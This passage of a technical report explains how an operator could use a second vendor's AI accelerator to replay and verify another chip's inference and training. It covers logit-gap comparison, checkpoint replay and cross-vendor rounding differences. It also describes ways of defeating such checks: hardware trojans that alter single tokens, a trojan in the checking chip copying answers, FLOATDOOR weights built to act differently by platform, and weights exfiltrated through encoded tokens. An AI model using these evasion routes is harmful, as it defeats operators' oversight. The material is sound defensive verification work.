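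Samsung makes both chips and memory, so some of these pairs share it as a supplier. If an operator checks a Blackwell GPU with Samsung memory against a Spyre, Samsung made components of both. Trainium3 avoids this overlap because its memory comes from SK hynix and Micron.

Intel could become a real alternative to TSMC for manufacturing, but it isn't one yet for most buyers. It signed the first outside customer for its advanced 18A process only in November 2026 and hasn't named the customer (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). An Intel label also doesn't guarantee a different foundry, since TSMC made Gaudi 3, Intel's previous AI accelerator. Anyone considering Crescent Island for this purpose would need to find out which foundry makes it.

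In theory, the best partner for an American accelerator is a recent Huawei Ascend made by SMIC with Huawei's own memory, because the two would differ in designer, foundry and memory supplier. An attacker working for one government would have trouble compromising both. But political restrictions make this pair very hard to buy. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could violate American export controls. From December 2027, a US law will also bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain SMIC's chips.

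Chinese operators, by contrast, have limited access to American accelerators. NVIDIA reported that by the end of its fiscal year in January 2026 it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market. American rules limited what it could sell there, and the Chinese government discouraged customers from buying its chips. In February 2026 the US government licensed small shipments of NVIDIA's H200, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United States, which adds another stop where someone could tamper with them. AMD had somewhat more success and began shipping its MI308 to some Chinese customers under license in late 2025.

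## How would one vendor's chips check another's AI computation?

In the procedures below, chip A does the original computation and chip B, a suitably different accelerator from another vendor, repeats some of it so the operator can compare the results. No one appears to have published a test of a complete cross-vendor check against a hardware trojan. But researchers have built and tested most of the parts for other purposes, such as catching cloud companies that secretly run a cheaper version of a model, or finding defective chips during training.

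### Checking one answer

To check one answer from a language model, the operator would:

1. Record the model, the input and the settings.
2. Store a hash of the output. (A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes if anyone alters the data.)
3. Run the prompt and the recorded answer through the same model on chip B.
4. Compare B's logits, or the internal values that one layer of the model passes to the next, with the record from chip A.
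5. Release the answer if they agree closely enough, and otherwise hold it back and investigate.

The record has to be detailed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what an exact repeat requires, including the versions of the model and software, the raw bytes of the prompt, the number formats, the arrangement of the chips and even the other requests in the same batch. A cross-vendor check can't reproduce all of this, because B's hardware and low-level software differ by design. But without the record, the operator could mistake a different version of the weights for a trojan. If the model used a tool such as web search, the record also needs what the tool returned.

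The hash prevents anyone from changing the record after learning which answers the operator will check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes using devices on the cables to hash everything that enters or leaves a cluster, so that an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. If the operator also chooses which answers to check at random after chip A has finished, a trojan cannot limit its tampering to answers that won't be checked.

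The best-tested way to compare tokens comes from Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*. Language models don't always write the highest-scoring token. The software usually adds some random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

total = logit + temperature × noise

The temperature is a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number for the random number generator, so chip B can use the same noise if the record includes the seed and both vendors' software generates random numbers in the same way. The comparator then calculates a gap for each token:

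gap = B's highest total − B's total for the token that A wrote

The gap is zero if B would have written the same token. In the earlier example of a model that reviews software, the trojan in chip A made the model write "safe". With the temperature at zero, B scores "unsafe" at 3.4 and "safe" at 2.1, so the gap is 1.3. Chips without a trojan also occasionally produce different tokens because of rounding, but mostly when two tokens are nearly tied, and then the gap is tiny.

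In tests with three open models, Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Their method could detect 4-bit compression of a model's weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens. The tests included different GPUs, but only from NVIDIA.

A trojan would also leave a different pattern from the changes they tested. Compression affects every token slightly, so it makes sense to average the gap over hundreds or thousands of tokens. A trojan might change only one token, and averaging over a thousand would reduce a gap of 1.3 to 0.0013. A comparator that looks for trojans should therefore examine the largest single gaps as well as the average.

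Internal values contain much more information than tokens. Karvonen and colleagues could detect the compressed weights from just two tokens by comparing a condensed form of these values. However, internal values can't show that the model chose the tokens in the answer. A dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the correct model, and submit the resulting internal values, which would match. A trojan that changed only the final choice of token would also leave the internal values correct. It is therefore safer to compare both the internal values and the tokens.

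### Why B replays A's tokens

Having chip B generate its own answer and comparing the two texts would be simpler, but it works poorly because a model chooses each token based on all the tokens before it. If chip A starts with "The" and chip B with "This" because the two words had nearly equal probabilities, the answers may have little wording in common even though both chips worked correctly.

A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even when only one vendor's chips are used. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, one of Alibaba's large Qwen models answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a smaller test in which 4 of 20 repeats on a GPU differed from the first run.

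A rough calculation shows how much replay helps. Suppose A and B agree on 98% of tokens when given the same preceding text, and their disagreements are independent. The chance that B would generate exactly the same 200-token answer as A is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If B instead replays A's tokens, it will disagree on about four of them, and the comparator can measure the size of each gap.

Replay is also faster than generation. A chip generating text has to finish one token before it can start the next, but a chip that already has the whole text can process all the tokens in parallel, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as fast.

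Replay makes a wrong token easier to overlook in one respect. If a trojan changes "unsafe" to "safe", the model will probably then explain why the software is safe. B's calculations will be consistent with nearly every word of that explanation, because it follows naturally from "safe". The only large gap may be at the token that the trojan changed.

### What to do about a mismatch

The operator can learn a lot by repeating the computation on more chips, because a stray bit flip is unlikely to happen twice and a defect in one chip won't appear in another.

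| Cause of the mismatch | Same A chip, run again | Another A chip |
|---|---|---|
| Random bit flip in A | Matches B | Matches B |
| Defect in one A chip | May differ from B again | Matches B |
| Trojan in every A chip, triggered by the input | Differs from B again | Differs from B |
| Trojan in every B chip, triggered by the input | Differs from B again | Differs from B |
| Bug in either vendor's software | Differs from B again | Differs from B |

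The last three causes look the same. A third vendor's chip can show which side is probably at fault. Engineers would still have to find the operation where the results first diverge and work out the correct result by other means to tell a hardware fault from a software fault.

Most persistent mismatches will probably be software problems. For one of the models that Karvonen and colleagues tested, a standard software package gave results that differed from the others by about as much as deliberately compressing some of the stored values would cause. An operator who gets many alarms like this may start to ignore them. Operators should also log mismatches that disappear on a second run, because a trojan triggered by time or a counter would look like a random bit flip.

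### Checking one training step

Training consists of many thousands of steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the chips calculate a gradient, which specifies how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. A program called the optimizer then updates the weights. Most optimizers also use earlier gradients. In simplified form, a typical one works like this:

average = 0.9 × previous average + 0.1 × gradient

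new weight = old weight − learning rate × average

Nine tenths of the average comes from earlier steps, so chip B needs the previous average as well as the weights and the batch to repeat the update. The previous average is part of the optimizer's state.

To check a step, the operator saves a checkpoint (the weights and the optimizer's state) before and after it, and stores a hash of each. B loads the earlier checkpoint, processes the same batch with the same random seed and learning rate, and calculates the gradient and the new weights. The comparator compares these with A's. The operator can use fewer B chips than A chips, because B can process the batch in pieces and add up the gradients.

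Checkpoints are large. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) note in *Verde* that the state of Adam, a widely used optimizer, takes up twice as much space as the weights. For a model with 8 billion 32-bit weights, the weights and optimizer state together take up 96 gigabytes. Hashing a checkpoint of this size took them around 15 seconds, so it makes sense to save one only at intervals and have B replay the steps in between.

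*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a cross-vendor test. The researchers wanted to catch cloud companies that cheat when they train a customer's model. They replayed training on nine types of NVIDIA GPU and one AMD accelerator, the MI300X, to measure how much honest gradients differ. They compared gradients rather than the updated weights because some of the operations that turn a gradient into new weights can shrink a deviation. Their check caught every form of cheating they tried, including leaving out a tenth of each batch and changing a single token of the input. It still worked when each replay covered 2,000 steps.

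This is encouraging, but it doesn't test trojans in large-scale training. Most of the language-model tests trained only about 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights. The method doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's state, and Su and colleagues warn that their limits may not be valid after a substantial change in the model, software or hardware.

AI companies already repeat training steps to find defective chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's training system repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, which is about one in 6,700 of all steps. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes hash checks that catch GPUs with faulty arithmetic circuits, which standard memory error correction doesn't cover. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption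 as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) found that repeating the latest step after a suspected error worked well for models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

A cross-vendor check would send some of these repeats to a different kind of chip. It should cover randomly chosen steps as well as suspicious ones, because a competent attacker would try to avoid suspicious measurements.

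An error in training has longer-lasting effects than an error in one answer, because every later step builds on it. Suppose a trojan corrupts step 5,000 and the operator checks only step 9,000. Both chips start from the same corrupted weights, so their results for step 9,000 match. A match is therefore evidence only about the steps that B replayed. If B finds a mismatch, the operator has to go back to a checkpoint from before the corruption, which may be much earlier than the step B was checking.

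Someone could also alter the weights between two checked intervals. To prevent this, Su and colleagues use the checkpoint at the end of each interval as the start of the next. The first checkpoint must match the original model, and the last must match the finished one.

### Why not compare two complete training runs?

Training the whole model twice, once on each vendor's chips, and comparing the results is an unreliable check because small differences grow during training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same data order and random seed, and the models had different weights. Such models can have similar overall accuracy but make very different predictions.

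*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes an experiment in which changing one weight by the smallest possible amount before training led to a substantially different final model. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed every other source of variation and found that altering a single weight early in training reliably made two runs diverge. The effect was much weaker later in training. Comparing two short runs that start from the same finished model might therefore be more informative, although stability varied a lot between tasks.

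Different weights at the end of two runs are therefore poor evidence of tampering. Similar test scores also give little assurance that nothing is wrong. Su and colleagues manipulated training to make a model give chosen wrong answers in ten cases. All ten manipulations succeeded, but the model's overall accuracy changed by only 0.024 percentage points.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern with real defective hardware. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests and paired each with a healthy one. During training, the models' average error stayed similar while their weights drifted apart. To measure the effect on a single step, they copied the healthy machine's weights to the defective one after every step, so that earlier differences couldn't accumulate. Starting B from A's checkpoint in a cross-vendor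 check keeps out earlier differences in much the same way.

### Who checks the comparator?

An attacker who controls the comparator can make it report a match every time, so the second vendor adds no protection. Ma and colleagues always ran the comparison on the healthy machine, but an operator who suspects trojans doesn't know which chip is healthy. The comparator should therefore run on neither A nor B.

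The comparator only has to check hashes, subtract one set of numbers from another, and test whether the differences are within a tolerance. An old or very simple processor, which is easier to inspect, can do this. The comparator should also control the release of answers directly, because an attacker could block an alarm that has to pass through a server they control.

The most detailed design for such a system is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. The design is meant for a different problem, which is how rival states such as the United States and China could verify an agreement to limit AI development. Each would want evidence that the other was keeping the agreement, but neither would trust the other's chips or want to reveal its own secrets.

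Cankaya advises against trying to build a chip that both sides would trust. Researchers have shown that a trojan can work by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuitry, and this is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya's design relies on several chips that different parties trust:

1. Devices on the network cables hash the data entering and leaving the data center's AI servers. Both states store the hashes.
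2. Later, the state that is checking picks some hashes at random. The other state supplies the data behind them, along with the details needed to repeat the computation.
3. The data goes to three small clusters in a guarded area, disconnected from outside networks. One state trusts the first cluster, the other state trusts the second, and a third party trusts the last. They have different supply chains, hardware and software.
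4. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation.
5. The clusters compare their conclusions. Nothing leaves the area unless they agree, and a disagreement leads to an investigation.

Each cluster can divide its work between a fast accelerator that nobody has to trust and a small trusted device. The trusted device sends the accelerator the inputs but not the claimed answer, which the accelerator could otherwise copy without doing the computation. The trusted device then compares the accelerator's result with the claimed answer.

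Having the comparator withhold A's result from chip B also helps against trojans, because a trojan in B then has to produce the same wrong answer as A by itself. If B received A's result, its trojan could copy it, which would hide any tampering in A without the attacker having to coordinate the triggers or the wrong answers.

Replaying recorded tokens partly undoes this protection, because B receives A's answer as part of its input. A trojan in B could read the next token and raise that token's logit. For the most important tokens, such as "safe" or "unsafe", the operator could give B only the preceding text and have it calculate the logits for the next token. This is slower if there are many such tokens, but many tasks have only a few.

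A company that owns both kinds of accelerator doesn't have to hide its data from a rival state, so it could leave out much of Cankaya's equipment. It could also investigate a mismatch more easily. The conclusions from Cankaya's clusters can be required to match exactly because each is very short, such as whether the computation was as claimed, but the clusters still have to deal with rounding to reach them. Cankaya prefers to reproduce the original chip's rounding exactly, which *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) does by simulating a GPU in software.

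No one has built and tested the whole system. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and lists many open questions, including how to install and power the equipment securely, how to tell a malicious mismatch from a technical fault, and how much information the states can accept leaking through faults. A device could cause a disagreement on purpose, so that whether a result appears reveals one bit of secret data. Cankaya suggests limiting the number of such faults. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified explanation of the design, says at Cankaya's request that many pieces still need extensive work.

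### What a match doesn't rule out

A tampered model behaves the same way on both chips, and poisoned training examples give both the same harmful gradient. The operator needs other protections against these attacks, such as checking where the data came from and comparing the weights' hash with one recorded when they were known to be good.

The check also depends on where B gets its copy of the weights. If B loads the original file, it will expose a weight-swapping trojan like that of Warnecke and colleagues. If the operator copies the weights from A's memory instead, B may receive the altered ones and produce results that match A's.

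Comparison misses most leaks, but replay helps if the secrets are hidden in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes repeating the random choice of each token with the recorded seed, which leaves little freedom to choose tokens that encode a message. Each token that fails to match could still carry up to about 17 bits of information if the model has 100,000 possible tokens. Replay does not help against secrets that leave through radio signals or hidden network traffic.

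A second vendor can increase the risk of a leak, because the weights are on two kinds of chip. If each vendor's chips had an independent 1% chance of containing a trojan that leaks weights, the chance that at least one vendor's chips did would be about 2%. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping the B chips off outside networks, which is easier if they are used only for checks.

A chip that shuts down produces no output for the comparator to check. The operator will notice quickly, but only after the damage is done. Google's system for training Gemini 2.5 could continue at about 97% of normal speed when a group of chips failed. This works well for isolated failures but would not help if a trojan shut down every chip of the same design on the same day.

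A second vendor helps here because its chips would probably keep working. If 10% of an operator's accelerators come from vendor B, the operator could use them for its most urgent work, much as an Airbus can fall back on its second type of flight computer. Regular cross-vendor checks make this more realistic because an operator that runs them already has a version of the model that works on B's chips. Those chips also need servers and network equipment that don't depend on vendor A.

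The operator has to decide in advance whether to keep serving answers if one vendor's chips shut down. If both vendors' chips must agree before an answer is released, a trojan in either can stop the whole service. If the operator continues without checks, an attacker could shut down vendor B's chips first and then use a trojan in vendor A's chips to corrupt answers. Continuing may be reasonable for a customer-service chatbot, but a model that approves payments or software updates should probably stop until another independent check is available.

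## Why do honest chips from different vendors disagree?

Chips from different vendors round differently, so their results routinely differ even without a trojan. The differences are usually very small, but occasionally they are large enough to change the model's answer.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. BF16, a common format for language models, keeps 8 significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. FP32 keeps 24, equivalent to about seven. When a result needs more digits than the format has, the chip rounds it to a nearby number that fits.

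The gap between neighboring floating-point numbers grows with their size. In BF16 the gap is 0.0078125 between 1 and 2, but 0.125 between 16 and 32, so a logit near 20 can only change in steps of 0.125.

Because of rounding, the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16:

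- Small numbers first: 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078125 than to 1, so the total is 1.0078125.
- The 1 earlier: 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

In FP32, whose steps near 1 are 65,536 times finer, both orders give the same total.

Most of a language model's running time goes to multiplying matrices, and each number in the result is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products. Chips usually add the products in FP32 and then round the total to BF16 for the next operation. If two chips' totals differ in the seventh decimal place but lie on either side of a BF16 rounding boundary, they round to values a whole BF16 step apart, and later layers then start from different numbers.

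### How the matrix units differ

An ordinary arithmetic circuit can add one product at a time and round after each. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes how a matrix unit instead adds a fixed number of products at once, rounds once, and carries the result into the next group. For a sum of 4,096 products, NVIDIA's A100 adds 8 at a time and rounds 512 times, while the newer H100 adds 16 at a time and rounds 256 times. In an example from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), a calculation whose exact answer is 1 came out as 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100.

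IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, would require rounding after every step. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) points out that this takes relatively expensive circuitry, which may not be worthwhile for AI because neural networks tend to tolerate rounding errors. NVIDIA introduced its matrix units in 2017, when no standard covered this kind of arithmetic. A newer industry standard defines some of the number formats but not how to add the numbers.

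Vendors don't document these details either. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, worked them out by feeding carefully chosen numbers to AMD's chips and studying the results, as the first two had already done for NVIDIA's. For 16-bit inputs and FP32 totals, they found:

| Chip | Products added at once | Extra bits kept while adding products | When the running total joins | Final rounding |
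|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | 1 | With the products | Truncation |
| NVIDIA H100 and B200 | 16 | 2 | With the products | Truncation |
| AMD MI100 | 4 for FP16, 2 for BF16 | All | With the products | To nearest |
| AMD MI210 and MI250 | 4, or 2 for some BF16 instructions | None: rounds after each addition | After the products | To nearest |
| AMD MI300A and MI300X | 8 | 1 | After the products | To nearest |

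A circuit has to line numbers up before adding them, as a person lines up decimal points. The smaller numbers can lose their rightmost digits in the process, and the extra bits preserve some of those digits. The running total is the sum of the earlier groups.

The last column is the clearest difference between the two vendors. Truncation drops whatever doesn't fit, and rounding to nearest picks the closest number that does. Take the sum 1 + 2⁻²³ + 2⁻²⁴, which is about 1.000000179. FP32 has no such number. The closest ones are:

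1 + 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.000000119

1 + 2⁻²² ≈ 1.000000238

The exact sum lies halfway between them. NVIDIA's rule drops the last digit and gives the lower number. AMD's chips break ties by choosing the number whose last binary digit is zero, which here is the higher one. Khattak and colleagues got that result from AMD hardware. The two chips therefore give different answers even though neither has malfunctioned.

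Truncation always pulls a total toward zero, whereas rounding to nearest errs in both directions, and this difference seems to matter for long sums. Khattak and colleagues used software models of the chips to build precise multiplications out of 16-bit pieces. NVIDIA's B200 had consistently larger errors than the AMD chips, and its errors grew with the length of the sum.

Some honest differences are large. When two BF16 products of opposite sign, both above about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in magnitude, should cancel, the MI100 correctly returns zero, but the MI210 and MI300 return the error value "not a number". A working language model should almost never produce numbers that large, but the designer of a comparator still can't assume that every honest mismatch is confined to the last few digits.

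Such quirks can also be hard to find, because random testing can miss a rare rounding rule just as it can miss a rare trojan trigger. One version of the researchers' MI300 model matched the real chip on a million random FP16 inputs but failed on one input in a run of 1.25 million. The final version matched on 10 million.

### One multiplication on an NVIDIA and an AMD chip

In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared an NVIDIA A100 with an AMD MI210, a competing chip from a comparable generation. In one test, they ran a single matrix multiplication from a small language model on both chips in three ways. The multiplication has 15,552 outputs, each a sum of 576 products.

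| Method | Outputs that differed between the chips |
|---|---|
| Each vendor's own software library | 14,738 |
| One program for both chips, using the matrix units and processing blocks of numbers in a fixed order | 15,211 |
| One program for both chips, adding one product at a time | 0 |

The largest difference was less than 0.00005. Fixing the order of the blocks didn't make the outputs match. Even within the first block, where each output is a sum of only 32 products, 1,022 of 1,728 outputs differed. That leaves the arithmetic inside the matrix units as the source of the differences.

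The MI210 can even give different totals for the same numbers, depending on their positions. Fuadi and colleagues added two products of 2⁻²⁴ to a running total of 1. The result was 1 + 2⁻²³ when the products were side by side, and 1 when there were eight places between them. This fits the design that Khattak and colleagues describe, in which the MI210 adds neighboring products to each other before adding them to the total. A single product of 2⁻²⁴ is lost to rounding when it is added to 1 on its own.

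The exact agreement in the third row is good evidence that the vendors' ordinary arithmetic matches, at least for this task. But adding one product at a time isn't a practical way to make the chips agree, because it leaves the matrix units idle, and they are the main reason to buy an accelerator.

### Four whole models on the same two chips

The researchers then ran four open language models on both chips in BF16, with identical weights and inputs. Jais 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are dense models, which use all their weights for every token. OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE are mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts.

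Repeat runs on the same chip reproduced every logit bit for bit where the researchers checked, so random variation between runs does not explain these results:

| Model | Bit-identical logits | Typical difference between logits | Identical responses | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 8B | 9.3% | 0.54 | 93.5% of 200 | 12.5 tokens on average |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 0.07 | 16.4% of 128 | Up to 1,024 tokens |
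| OLMoE | 14.2% | 0.15 | 34.4% of 128 | 1,024 tokens |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5.6% | 0.12 | 0.8% of 128 | Up to 1,024 tokens |

The typical difference between honest chips is the square root of the mean squared difference that Fuadi and colleagues report. In the earlier example of a model that reviews software, the trojan added 2.0 to one logit. That is 27 times the typical difference for Llama but less than four times that for Jais, so a tolerance that suits one model may be badly wrong for another. Part of the difference between honest chips may be a shift common to all the logits, which doesn't affect what the model writes.

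The share of identical responses depends more on response length than on differences between the chips. Given the same preceding text, the two chips chose the same token 98.8% of the time for Jais and 99.85% of the time for OLMoE. The chips therefore disagreed about eight times as often per token on Jais, but its responses were so short that most ended before a disagreement occurred. Over 1,024 tokens, even OLMoE's low disagreement rate is enough to make most responses diverge.

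Accuracy hardly differed between the NVIDIA and AMD chips. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama scored 66.93% on NVIDIA and 67.04% on AMD, while Qwen1.5-MoE scored 60.48% on NVIDIA and 60.74% on AMD. On a set of science questions, Llama again did slightly better on AMD, but Qwen did slightly worse.

In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding difference can also change which expert processes a token when two experts have nearly equal router scores. The token then passes through different weights on the two chips. In OLMoE's first layer, the model used the same eight experts on both chips 99.5% of the time, but in the last three layers the figure was between 82% and 85%. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the choices matched in every layer for only 16.9% of tokens. So for these models, a large difference in the internal values of a late layer can occur without a trojan.

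About two thirds of the first-layer disagreements in OLMoE occurred at positions where the scores of the last expert chosen and the first one left out were within one BF16 step of each other. Only 2.8% of positions had scores that close.

These results come from one pair of chips, both several years old, and from models of up to 14 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions. Larger models and longer answers may well diverge more. The researchers also didn't compare either chip with a more precise calculation, so the results don't show which vendor's chip was closer to the right answer.

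### What higher precision achieves

Rounding to finer steps makes each difference smaller, so Fuadi and colleagues ran the AMD chip in FP32 while the NVIDIA chip stayed in BF16. For Jais, this cut the mean squared difference between logits by 43%, but took 3.15 times as long and 2.55 times as much memory. Even then, only 11.2% of logits were bit-identical, up from 9.3%. Leaving the MLPs, the layers that process each token separately, in BF16 kept 94% of the improvement and took 1.3 times as long as running everything in BF16.

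For the mixture-of-experts models, the same change increased the disagreement. OLMoE's mean squared difference rose by 11%, and agreement on the first layer's experts fell from 99.5% to 92.9%. The AMD chip was now rounding more finely than the NVIDIA chip, which moved its results further from NVIDIA's, even if it brought them closer to the exact ones.

Using FP32 on both chips worked much better, making 98.4% of OLMoE's responses identical. This is somewhat awkward for a cross-vendor check, because chip A would have to do all its everyday work in FP32, not just the part that chip B repeats. On the AMD chip, OLMoE took 24% longer in FP32 and needed twice the memory.

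FP16, another 16-bit format, has finer steps than BF16 but can't hold numbers above 65,504. One of Jais's internal values reaches about 120,000, so the model failed in FP16.

The researchers also trained a small correction to bring the AMD chip's logits closer to NVIDIA's. The correction fitted the training responses but slightly increased the mismatch on new ones. The researchers think the mismatch behaves like rounding noise, which a fixed correction can't predict.

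### When the difference gets into training

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each token. Fuadi and colleagues trained several students from OLMoE, changing only the chip or number format that produced the teacher's probabilities. Repeating the run with the teacher on NVIDIA hardware produced exactly the same student. Running the teacher on AMD hardware instead produced a student that answered 431 MMLU questions (3.1%) differently, though its accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

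The AMD teacher running in FP32 was slightly closer to the NVIDIA teacher, but its student answered 748 questions differently. Small differences in the training material evidently have no simple relationship to differences in the trained model.

The effect is modest compared with ordinary variation. Reordering the training data changed 2,445 answers. The student's accuracy was also only about 26% on four-option questions, barely better than guessing, so many of its answers were probably near ties. But an operator who fixes the data order still can't make an AMD chip round like an NVIDIA one. This is another reason to start both chips from the same checkpoint and compare single steps.

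### TPUs, other GPUs and a CPU

*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, November 2026) is a larger study that covers more kinds of chip and a different kind of model. Pazienza ran AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins and the molecules attached to them, on two generations of Google TPU, three NVIDIA GPUs and an Intel CPU. For each random seed, AlphaFold 3 produces five candidate structures and ranks them by a confidence-based score. The main comparison used 60 proteins, each with an attached molecule, and five seeds per protein.

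| Change | Predictions with a different structure ranked first | Predictions that switched between correct and incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the program again on the same TPU | 0% | 0% |
| Compiling it again on the same NVIDIA L4 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| TPU v5e to TPU v6e | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| TPU v6e to NVIDIA L4 | 20.7% | 3.3% |

No candidate structure was bit-identical on any two kinds of chip. But when the top-ranked structure changed, the attached molecule typically moved by less than 0.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimeter). Pazienza counted a position as correct if it was within 2 ångströms of the measured one and passed some validity checks. Changing the random seed switched about 10% of predictions between correct and incorrect, roughly three times as many as changing the chip did.

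Most changes seem to have occurred when the two best scores were nearly tied. Pazienza sorted the predictions by the gap between those scores. The TPUs disagreed on 38% of predictions in the fifth with the smallest gaps and 7% in the fifth with the largest. On one TPU, adding random noise about twice as large as BF16's biggest rounding error to the network's intermediate results changed the top-ranked structure about as often as switching to a new chip did.

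Two chips from one vendor disagreed about as often as chips from two vendors. NVIDIA's H100 and A100 ranked different structures first in 20.7% of predictions, the same rate as Google's TPU v6e and NVIDIA's L4, although recompiling accounts for about half of the disagreement between the H100 and A100. For an operator who already checks one generation of GPU against another, moving to a second vendor may therefore add less numerical disagreement than expected. The study didn't include AMD chips because Google's cloud didn't offer any.

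Higher precision on every chip was again the remedy. With the main part of the network in FP32 and matrix multiplication at its most precise setting, all pairs of TPUs and GPUs agreed on the top-ranked structure in at least 98% of predictions. The TPU v6e and the L4 needed both changes to agree this often. The predictions took about 1.5 times as long, and the coordinates were still not bit-identical.

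### Why the scores barely move

Large comparisons of accuracy give the same impression as the MMLU results. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 language models on questions about supplied documents. Seven models ran on both NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI300X, and their accuracy differed between the chips by 0.24 to 0.94 percentage points. In the six cases where Roig made the comparison, changing the temperature setting on one kind of chip had a larger effect than changing the chip. The rate of invented answers differed by up to 2.58 points between the chips, but on the same model it also differed by 2.38 points between two servers with the same NVIDIA chips. Intel's Gaudi 3 gave similar results to the others on most of the models it ran.

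Nine logits in ten can differ while the scores stay within a point of each other, mainly because most of the differences don't change the output. At a temperature of zero, if the leading token's logit is 3 higher than the next, an error of 0.1 in either logit doesn't change which token is chosen. In an example from the fingerprinting paper, three setups gave three different sets of logits for a question about the 1966 World Cup, but only one produced a different token.

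When rounding flips a near tie, either token may be a reasonable choice. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another setup, "know" had 46.64% and "have" had 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

The changes that do affect answers also tend to cancel out. In the distillation experiment, 431 answers changed, but the number of correct answers rose by only about 27, because some answers went from wrong to right, others from right to wrong, and some from one wrong option to another. An average over thousands of questions hides nearly all of these changes, just as it hid Su and colleagues' tampering with training.

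Long reasoning is a partial exception. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at zero temperature on 12 combinations of NVIDIA GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 percentage points, or about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. The model could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and an early change of one word can lead it to a different solution. When the model ran in FP32, the variation almost disappeared. If two chips produce different answers after thousands of tokens of reasoning, that alone is weak evidence of tampering, even when one answer is plainly wrong.

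### Disagreements that don't come from the chip

Software can also cause persistent mismatches, as it did in one of Karvonen and colleagues' tests. In Roig's comparison, the largest gap was for the model DeepSeek V3.1. With the shorter documents, the model made up answers to 14.4% of the questions designed to detect fabrication when it ran on AMD chips, compared with 6% to 8% on NVIDIA chips. Roig suspects the serving software was the cause, because the version on the AMD servers was about two months older. The anomaly disappeared with longer documents.

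Even on the same chip, the same software can give different results. On the L4, the compiler for AlphaFold 3 can time several versions of an operation and keep the fastest, so it may choose a different version each time. When Pazienza switched the timing off, recompiling changed none of the 300 top-ranked structures.

The model itself can also cause a mismatch. *FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle et al., 2026) demonstrated that someone can prepare a model's weights to make it behave differently on different platforms, so a mismatch alone does not implicate the chip.

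## How can a checker tell tampering from rounding?

A comparator that receives results from two vendors' chips needs a tolerance, which is the largest difference it will accept. Rounding alone will trigger alarms if the tolerance is too tight, but an attacker can make small changes that pass if it is too loose.

False alarms add up quickly. Suppose an operator checks a million answers a day and no one has tampered with any of them:

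| Chance of a false alarm per answer | False alarms per day | Honest answers needed to confirm the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 3 million |

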